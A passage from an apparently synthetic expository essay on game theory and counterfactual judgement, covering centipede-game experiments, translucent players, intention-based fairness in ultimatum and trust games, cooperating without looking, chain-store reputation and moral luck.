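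Forward induction requires strong belief in rationality, a belief that players keep as long as nothing they have seen contradicts it. Pacuit and Roy report that most theorists now also explain backward induction by assuming that players are rational and share a strong belief in one another's rationality. But this assumption explains the course of the game better than it explains the players' plans. Battigalli and De Vito describe a four-turn game in which Ann ends the game at once whether the players reason forwards or backwards. If she continued and Ben reasoned forwards, he would decide that she was a "simpleton" who expected him always to continue, and he would continue for one turn to take advantage of this. If he reasoned backwards, he would think she had continued by mistake, and he would stop. Since Ann never continues, an observer could not tell which way Ben reasons.

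### Centipede games in the laboratory

In 1992, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported experiments in which two players took turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money, which ended the game, or pass, which made both piles grow. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the money at once. The first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. In 23 games, both players passed on every turn, and the rest ended in between.

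McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players think there is a small chance of meeting an altruist who always continues. The three-turn game with Ann and Ben shows how this belief could affect selfish players. Suppose 5% of people in Ann's position are altruists. A selfish Ann would like Ben to mistake her for one of them, but if every selfish Ann continued, he would no longer be fooled. In equilibrium, 1 in 19 of the selfish Anns continues, so half of those who continue are altruists. Ben is then indifferent between his options, and he continues a quarter of the time, just often enough to make a selfish Ann indifferent too. Only about 10% of Anns would continue in such a short game. With more turns and faster-growing payoffs, selfish players have much more to gain from continuing early on.

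Experiments with chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead, have produced conflicting results. In 2009, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69% of the games they ran at chess tournaments ended on the first turn, and that every grandmaster who moved first ended the game immediately. In 2011, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reported that only about 4% of their chess players' games ended on the first turn, and that none of their grandmasters stopped there.

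Levitt and his colleagues also had their chess players play a counting game in which two people take turns adding to a total and whoever reaches 100 wins. The best way to play is to reason backwards from 100, which doesn't require guessing what the opponent believes. Many players did this well, but those who did were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game. So an inability to reason backwards cannot fully explain why people continue.

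Their opinions of their opponents seem to matter more. In a laboratory experiment, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that students stopped on the first turn about 3% of the time against other students, compared with about 30% when they knew they were playing chess players. The students had more reason to expect a chess player to stop on the next turn, and presumably had not become better at reasoning. Continuing pays best against a partner who is likely to continue, even though backward induction leads to stopping. But this does not explain why one group of grandmasters stopped at once and the other did not, unless the two groups expected very different things of their opponents.

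### Players who think a change of plan would show

Ben sees Ann's move before he replies, so his reply can depend on it. In games where players choose at the same time, theorists usually assume that if one player switched strategies, the others' choices would stay the same. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2018) drop this assumption. A translucent player believes that if she switched strategies, the others might find out and change theirs.

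In one example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm a small reward r, and being sued costs it a larger penalty p. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which suing counts as defecting. Each firm does better by suing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both sue than if neither does. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and someone might leak it.

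Suppose a firm expects the other not to sue, but believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. Not suing is worth 0 to it. Suing is worth

r − εp

so the firm should not sue if εp is greater than r. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of a leak, suing is worth −1. If the firms could keep their decisions completely secret, suing would be worth 1. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

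The firm believes that its decision to sue would cause the other firm to sue, so its restraint can be rational under causal decision theory. It is not treating its decision as a sign of what the other firm will do, as someone who opens only one box in Newcomb's problem might. But as long as neither firm decides to sue, neither learns whether such a decision would leak.

Halpern and Pass also ask which strategies remain possible when every player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, believes that they believe the same of her, and so on. If players can hold any beliefs about how others would respond to a switch, these assumptions rule out very few strategies. They eliminate a strategy only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some other strategy, and the test is then repeated on the strategies that are left. Not suing survives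 in the example because its best result is 0, while the worst result of suing is −19. If players must believe that a switch would leave everyone else's strategies and beliefs unchanged, only suing survives.

### Comparing translucency with what people do

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. In its prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and thinks Ben will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability α, and would then defect.

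- If she cooperates, she expects βb − c.
- If she defects, Ben cooperates only if he was going to and does not notice, so she expects (1 − α)βb.

Cooperating is better when the difference between these is positive, which means

αβb > c

With a benefit of 10, a cost of 1 and a β of 0.5, Ann should cooperate if α is above 0.2. If α is 0, she should always defect. Her decision depends on whether she believes Ben would notice, even if she is wrong about him.

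In most of these experiments, the players are anonymous and use computers, so nobody could notice a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring in beliefs from everyday life, where others often can notice one, and that these beliefs are probably wrong in the experiments. They cite Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, who found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. They also cite experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people litter less and give more to a common pool.

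Their model correctly predicts the direction of several experimental results. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is higher. People also contribute more to a common pool when the group is larger. Suppose each of N players has a dollar, and everyone receives ρ for each dollar that anyone contributes. By keeping her dollar, a player gains 1 − ρ. But each of the other N − 1 players might have contributed, notice that she has not, and keep their own dollar, which would cost her ρ. She should therefore contribute if

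αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ

If ρ is 0.4, αβ must be above 0.5 in a group of 4, but only above 0.1 in a group of 16.

When firms compete on price, larger groups cooperate less, as the model predicts. The firm with the lowest price makes all the sales, so one firm can ruin an agreement to keep prices high by undercutting the rest. If each competitor independently cooperates with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them do is 0.8 with one competitor and about 0.41 with four.

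Some rival theories fit the evidence less well. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make random errors but are less likely to make errors that would lose them more, predicts that people never cooperate more than half the time in a prisoner's dilemma. In one experiment where the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, nearly 80% of people cooperated. But Capraro and Halpern find that a theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts all the same patterns as translucency. These patterns therefore cannot show that people cooperate because they believe they are translucent.

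Another result fits translucency better. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 90% of people defected in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't. If Ben has already made his choice and Ann knows what it is, he cannot change it by noticing hers, so translucency gives her no reason to cooperate. Shafir and Tversky instead attributed the result to what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their own choice could influence the other player's, although they know, unlike translucent players, that it cannot.

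To tell these explanations apart, experimenters would need to ask people how likely they think others are to notice a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern leave measuring this probability, α, to future work, and they expect that several causes contribute to cooperation. They also mention that Ann may cooperate because she thinks people she knows might find out if she defected, and would think worse of her. This worry does not depend on the other player's reply, so it could explain why people share money in experiments where the other person has no move to make.

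## Judging people by what they would have done

People judge one another for what they have done, as Ann's acquaintances would if she defected. They also judge one another by acts that never happened, as Maya may judge her manager by a refusal he has not given. People who know that others judge them this way have a further reason to think about actions they reject. Maya's manager might grant a raise he would rather refuse because he has considered what his staff would conclude from a refusal.

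### The offer a proposer did not make

In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, both get nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used a version in which the proposer had at most two offers to choose from. One was always 8 for herself and 2 for the responder (8/2), and the other varied.

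| What the proposer could have offered instead | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

Rejecting 8/2 costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8 in all four games. A responder who cared only about the final payoffs would therefore treat the offer the same way each time. Falk and colleagues conclude that economists cannot explain such rejections if they value an action only by its consequences and ignore the alternatives.

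The alternatives matter because they help the responder work out what the proposer is like. Suppose he initially thinks she is equally likely to be greedy or fair-minded, and has the following beliefs about how often each type would offer 8/2.

| Alternative | Greedy proposer offers 8/2 | Fair-minded proposer offers 8/2 | His credence that she is greedy after she offers 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | Always | 10% of the time | 0.91 |
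| 2/8 | Always | Half the time | 0.67 |
| Nothing else | Always | Always | 0.50 |
| 10/0 | Half the time | Always | 0.33 |

These opinions are made up, but they put the four games in the same order as the rejection rates. When the alternative is 2/8, even a fair-minded proposer may keep 8 for herself, since her only other option is to give 8 away. When the alternative is 10/0, 8/2 is the more generous offer.

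The 18% who rejected 8/2 when the proposer had no choice could not have been punishing her for choosing it, so they presumably disliked the unequal result itself. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) describes earlier experiments in which a random device sometimes made the first player's choice. People punished harmful choices and rewarded helpful ones less when the device made them than when a person did, but many still did both.

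Another experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher separates punishing the proposer from reducing inequality. In the usual game, where the alternative was 5/5, 56% of responders rejected an 8/2 offer. In a second version, rejecting took 2 from each player, leaving 6 for the proposer and nothing for the responder. The gap stayed at 6, so rejecting could not reduce inequality, but 19% still rejected. About a third of the rejections in the usual game may therefore come from a wish to hurt someone who chose an unfair offer.

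Rejection rates vary between studies. *Fairness overrides reputation* notes that almost 28% of responders in a study by Matthias Sutter rejected an 8/2 offer when the alternative was 10/0, compared with 9% in the original experiment. It still treats the main pattern as established, which is that responders reject most often when the proposer could have made a more equal offer.

### How alternatives change what an offer means

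Falk and Fischbacher also asked 111 students in Zurich to rate how kind various divisions of 10 Swiss francs would be, from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (kindest). The students gave 8/2 an average of −72 when the other person could have chosen any whole-number division. The average was −48 when the only alternative was 2/8, −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when all the alternatives were worse for the student. Falk and Fischbacher explain that you can't blame someone for being mean if she did the best she could.

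Ratings of generous offers followed a similar pattern. The students rated 2/8 at +62 when the other person could have chosen any division, but at +41 when it was her only option or the least generous one. Even if someone is generous by nature, choosing the least generous option available is no evidence of it.

Falk and Fischbacher build these judgements into a formula. The kindness of an offer is

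φ = ϑ × (the responder's payoff − the proposer's payoff)

where ϑ, the intention factor, is 1 if the proposer fully intended the result. If she had no relevant alternative, ϑ falls to a number ε between 0 and 1, which measures how much the responder minds unequal results that nobody intended. For 8/2 the difference in payoffs is −6. If she could have offered 5/5, its kindness is −6. If she could not have offered anything better, its kindness is −6ε.

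The formula fits less well when the alternative is 2/8. In its simple version, any better offer counts against the proposer, so 2/8 makes her look as bad as 5/5 does. In the full version, ϑ is smaller the further the better offer would have left her behind the responder. Offering 2/8 would have put her 6 behind, as far as 8/2 puts him behind her, so ϑ falls to ε and she looks no worse than if she had had no choice. The actual rejection rate of 27% lies between the rates when the alternative is 5/5 and when she has no choice. Responders seem to make some allowance for what the better offer would have cost her, but less than the full formula implies.

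A responder also has to consider what the proposer knew. In a 1996 experiment by John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser, players divided chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the chips gave the proposer three times as much money. Responders rejected unequal divisions of the money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value. A proposer who was not aware of it could not have passed up an equal division of the money on purpose.

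### Trust that somebody chose to give

Judging a choice by its alternatives can also make people kinder. *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games* (McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 2003) compared two versions of a game. In the first, one player can either end the game, which gives both players $20, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give them both $25, or take $30 and leave the first player with $15. In the other version, the first player has no choice, and the second player always decides.

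About two thirds of the second players chose the equal $25 when the first player had trusted them voluntarily, but only about a third did when the first player had no choice. The second player faced the same two pairs of payoffs in both versions, so theories based only on payoffs predict no difference. According to *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games*, such theories assume that people's preferences over final payoffs do not depend on which alternatives were available earlier.

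The first player's giving up $20 is evidence of what he expected. If c is his credence that the second player will choose the equal payoffs, trusting her is worth 25c + 15(1 − c), which is more than 20 only if c is above 1/2. By trusting her, he shows that he thinks she is more likely than not to treat him well, and he risks $5 on it. Ben reasons similarly when he infers that Ann would not have given up a certain payoff of 2 unless she was going to the Chopin concert.

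Her response also determines whether trusting her was sensible. If second players return voluntary trust two thirds of the time, he earns an average of $21.67 by trusting. If they returned it only a third of the time, as they do with forced trust, he would average $18.33 and do better to take the $20.

Other experiments suggest that intentions matter less for rewards than for punishments. James Cox found that second players returned about a third more when the first player had chosen to trust them than when the experimenter had imposed the same payoffs. But Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found that second players rewarded first players at least as much when the first players had no less kind option as when they had one. One possible reason is that a generous person may help others whether or not they have been kind to her first, whereas few people want to hurt someone who has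 done them no wrong.

### Would he have cooperated if it had cost him more?

Suppose a colleague agrees to proofread your paper, but first asks how many pages it has. He has been as helpful as someone who agrees at once, but you may trust him less because his question suggests he might have refused if the paper had been longer.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this reaction with what they call the envelope game. In each round, Omar can cooperate with Rosa or defect. A sealed envelope contains the amount he would gain by defecting, and he can open it before he chooses. Rosa sees whether he opens it and whether he cooperates, and then decides whether to end the relationship. If she continues, there is another round with probability 0.8.

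| What happens in a round | Omar gets | Rosa gets |
|---|---|---|
| Omar cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Omar defects when the temptation is low (probability 0.75) | 2 | −5 |
| Omar defects when the temptation is high (probability 0.25) | 10 | −5 |

If they always cooperate, Omar can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to 5. Suppose Rosa ends the relationship if he opens the envelope or defects. Once he has looked, he has nothing to gain by cooperating, so he should defect whatever the note says. Before he looks, he expects to get

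(0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 4

from defecting. This is less than 5, so he does better to leave the envelope closed and cooperate. In general, if he earns a in each round of cooperation, another round follows with probability w, and the temptation is c_l with probability p and c_h otherwise, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c_l + (1 − p) × c_h

If Rosa lets him look and ends the relationship only if he defects, Omar can cooperate when the temptation is 2 and defect when it is 10. This strategy is worth about 8.1 to him, but Rosa would lose 1.25 on average, so she would be better off without him. She could trust him to cooperate after looking only if a / (1 − w), which is 5 here, were at least as large as the highest temptation, which is 10.

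Omar's cooperation after looking is therefore poor evidence of what he would do next time. If Rosa sees him open an envelope and cooperate, the note probably said 2, and she still doesn't know whether he would have cooperated if it had said 10. If he cooperates without opening it, she knows he would have done the same whichever note was inside.

Rosa should not read too much into this second fact. Omar would have cooperated if the temptation had been high, because he would not have known that it was high. If he had known, he would have taken the 10, given these payoffs. He is reliable because he avoids information, and he is no more principled than a partner who looks. Hoffman and colleagues use the model to explain why people admire those who act on principle and distrust politicians who follow the polls. The model explains why principled people might be trustworthy, but a person who merely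 avoids looking would be just as trustworthy as long as nobody told him what was in the envelope.

The model also implies that people should not always mind when others calculate. If the high temptation were 4 instead of 10, Omar would cooperate even after looking, so Rosa could let him look. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who would gain little by cutting you out of a deal compared with what he would lose if you stopped working with him. Rosa could also let Omar look if his occasional defections did her little harm.

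Hoffman and colleagues argue that even if Omar never opens the envelope, Rosa does better to watch it as long as there is a small chance that he could. They also ran simulations in which strategies with high payoffs spread. Cooperation without looking often became established, but so did a much worse outcome, in which one side always defects and the other always ends the relationship. That outcome is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs are.

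The explanation depends on people being unable to look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people who calculate often reveal it by hesitating or asking questions. They cite an experiment in which participants thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of those who hesitated. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to people who deal with each other only once.

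### Cooperation without calculation in experiments

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people avoid calculating to impress others. In one experiment, participants could find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them before deciding whether to do it. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision.

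Observers trusted people who cooperated without calculating more than people who calculated before cooperating, and the uncalculating cooperators did prove more trustworthy. The first result could have made this signal worthless, because an observer would learn nothing if everybody cooperated quickly whenever someone was watching. Jordan and colleagues found that uncalculating cooperation remained informative even though some people were clearly doing it for show.

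Observers partly discount generosity that may be for show. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), participants chose between a generous and a mean way of sharing money with someone else. Some knew from the start that they would later want another player to trust them and that this choice might affect whether that player did, while others did not know. When the other player could be sure of what they had chosen, generosity by those who had not known was a more persuasive sign of trustworthiness than generosity that could have been strategic or falsely claimed.

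The players deciding whom to trust were in effect asking whether each person would have been generous with nothing to gain. The answer was plain for people who had not known about the later game, since as far as they knew they had nothing to gain, but the players had to guess about the others. Some caution was justified, because ungenerous participants who could lie about their choice did so, and then proved untrustworthy.

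### Acting to avoid a bad inference

Someone who expects others to judge her by her alternatives has to consider that judgment when she chooses. When a proposer can offer either 8/2 or 5/5, responders reject 44% of 8/2 offers, so offering 8/2 earns her an average of about 4.5. Offering 5/5 earns her 5 if the responder accepts, so she should offer it even if she cares only about money. When her alternative is 10/0, offering 8/2 earns her an average of about 7.3, because responders see it as the kinder choice and reject it less often.

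Reputation can also make people behave more harshly. Suppose Nadia owns cafés in two towns. Leo decides whether to open a competing café in the first town, and then Mia decides whether to open one in the second. The payoffs in each town are the same as before, with Nadia getting 5 if her competitor stays out, 2 if she accommodates the competitor and 0 if she fights. Selten's chain-store argument implies that she would accommodate both if everyone knew that she cared only about her profits.

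In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this conclusion can change if entrants have a little doubt about the incumbent. Suppose Leo and Mia think there is a 30% chance that Nadia is a fighter, who always fights whatever it costs her. In fact, she cares only about profits.

1. In the second town, Nadia has no reputation left to protect, so she would accommodate Mia. Mia therefore stays out only if her credence that Nadia is a fighter is at least 1/2.
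2. If Nadia accommodates Leo, Mia learns that she is not a fighter, because a fighter would never have done that. Mia enters, and Nadia earns 2 + 2 = 4.
3. If Nadia fights Leo and this keeps Mia out, she earns 0 + 5 = 5.
4. She can't fight every time, though. If she did, Mia would learn nothing from a fight, would still have a credence of 0.3, and would enter. In equilibrium, Nadia fights with probability 3/7. A fight then raises Mia's credence to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), or 0.5, which makes Mia indifferent. Mia stays out two thirds of the time, so fighting and accommodating are both worth 4 to Nadia.
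5. Leo therefore faces a fighter with probability 0.3, and a Nadia who is pretending to be one with probability 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.3. The total is 0.6, so he stays out.

A credence of 0.3 that Nadia is a fighter is too low to keep an entrant out of the last town, but it is enough in the first, because she has a reason to imitate a fighter there. With these payoffs, an entrant stays out if his credence is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including his own. If she has cafés in 20 towns and entrants start with a credence of 0.1, the first 17 entrants stay out.

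She never has to fight any of those 17. If she accommodated one of them, she would reveal that she was not a fighter, and everyone after that would enter. She expects them to draw that conclusion, so she has a reason to fight anyone who enters, and they stay out because they know she has that reason.

This account requires the entrants to suspect that Nadia might be someone who always fights, but they might suspect some other peculiarity instead. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved that, in a long enough game, almost any outcome that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself can be an equilibrium if a suitable peculiarity has a small probability. The theory therefore explains how a reputation for toughness could be worth having, but it predicts little until we know what people suspect.

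A fight is also weaker evidence of character than it seems. After Nadia fights Leo, Mia is only 50% confident that Nadia is a fighter, because someone who cared only about profits might have fought him too. If Mia entered, Nadia would accommodate her.

### Do people do what they say they would do?

Experimenters often find out what people would do by asking them, using the strategy method. Participants state in advance what they will do in every situation that might arise. The experimenter then carries out whichever choice applies, so participants have a financial reason to answer carefully. In the more usual direct-response method, the experimenter observes how participants respond to what actually happens.

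Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used the strategy method for their four small ultimatum games. Responders said whether they would accept each possible offer before they learned which one the proposer made. Some of the rejections counted in the 44% were therefore of an offer the responder never received. If the experimenters had waited for real offers of 8/2, they would have had no data from responders whose proposer chose 5/5.

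Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods in 2011. They found no difference in 16, a difference in 4 and mixed results in the other 9. Differences were more common for punishment, which people tended to use less when they decided in advance. This makes sense if people punish partly out of anger and don't fully anticipate how angry they will be. The punishment finding also fits the election experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which supposing a result changed students' estimates less than learning it did.

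The rejection rates in the ultimatum games may therefore be too low. The differences between the four games are probably more reliable, since Brandts and Charness found no effect that appeared with the strategy method but not with direct responses.

Observers who cannot ask a person what they would have done have to rely on how that person has behaved elsewhere. According to *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, a 2022 review, people who cooperate in one experimental game tend to cooperate in others, and participants prefer partners who have cooperated before. People also trust charity donors more than non-donors. Donors were more cooperative in many studies, though the review also cites conflicting evidence.

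These findings support judgements about situations that resemble ones an observer has already seen, but they give much less support to judgements about how someone would behave under a temptation she has never faced. Milchtaich objected to sequential equilibrium in 2026 on the grounds that nobody ever sees beliefs about unreached situations confirmed, and the same objection applies here. If an employer never lets a clerk handle cash because he thinks she would steal it, she has no chance to prove him wrong.

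### Blaming someone for an act that did not happen

Even if an observer is right about what someone would have done, it may be unfair to blame her for it. Responders in the ultimatum game avoid this problem because they blame the proposer for an offer she actually made, and use the other offer only to work out why she made it. Blaming a clerk for a theft she would have committed is different, because she has stolen nothing.

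Philosophers discuss such cases as examples of moral luck, the idea that people can deserve praise or blame for things that depended partly on luck. In a 1979 essay, Thomas Nagel compares an officer in a Nazi concentration camp with a man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina. The second man might also have become a camp officer if he had stayed. If he was luckier than the officer but no better, it seems wrong to blame the officer so much more. But it also seems wrong to treat a man who has harmed nobody as a war criminal.

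Michael Zimmerman proposed a solution in 2002. Suppose two clerks are equally dishonest. One finds an unlocked till and empties it. The other would have done the same, but her till was locked. Zimmerman holds that the first clerk is responsible for more things than the second, since only she is to blame for a theft. But he thinks they are blameworthy to the same degree, because they differ only in luck. In his view, the second clerk is to blame even though she did nothing that she is to blame for.

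This is plausible for the clerks because the only difference between their situations is a lock. The clerk who did not steal is already dishonest, and her dishonesty makes the counterfactual true. This is much less plausible for the man in Argentina. If he had stayed in Germany, he would have spent years among different people and under a different government, which could have changed his character. The counterfactual might be true mainly because of that change, in which case it would be weak evidence of what he is like now.

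Zimmerman's view may also spread blame too widely. Most people would probably do something terrible under enough pressure, so if every such counterfactual counted, almost everyone would be seriously to blame. One could count only acts a person would commit in circumstances close to her own, but then luck matters again, because it helps determine which circumstances are close.

Chance raises a further difficulty. Suppose the second clerk was undecided, and there was a 60% chance that she would have stolen the money if the till had been unlocked. On some accounts of counterfactuals described earlier, it is neither true nor false that she would have stolen it. Zimmerman would need to say whether she deserves the thief's full blame, 60% of it or none. We can avoid the question by criticising her for what was actually true of her, that she was seriously tempted to steal.

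Using what someone would have done to decide whether to trust her is easier to justify than using it to punish her, because it does not require a view about what she deserves. The interviewer in Demski and Garrabrant's example can reasonably refuse to hire a security guard that would steal, even if it has never stolen anything. He is protecting his property, and he would have the same reason to refuse if the guard could not help being disposed to steal. Punishing the guard for thefts it had not committed would need a different justification.

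Maya can see that she may be judging her manager unfairly without settling these questions. After her colleague's remark, she thinks a budget freeze is more likely than her manager having a low opinion of her. If there is a freeze, he would refuse because he has no money to give her. She has good reason to look for another job, but not yet to think he is mean.
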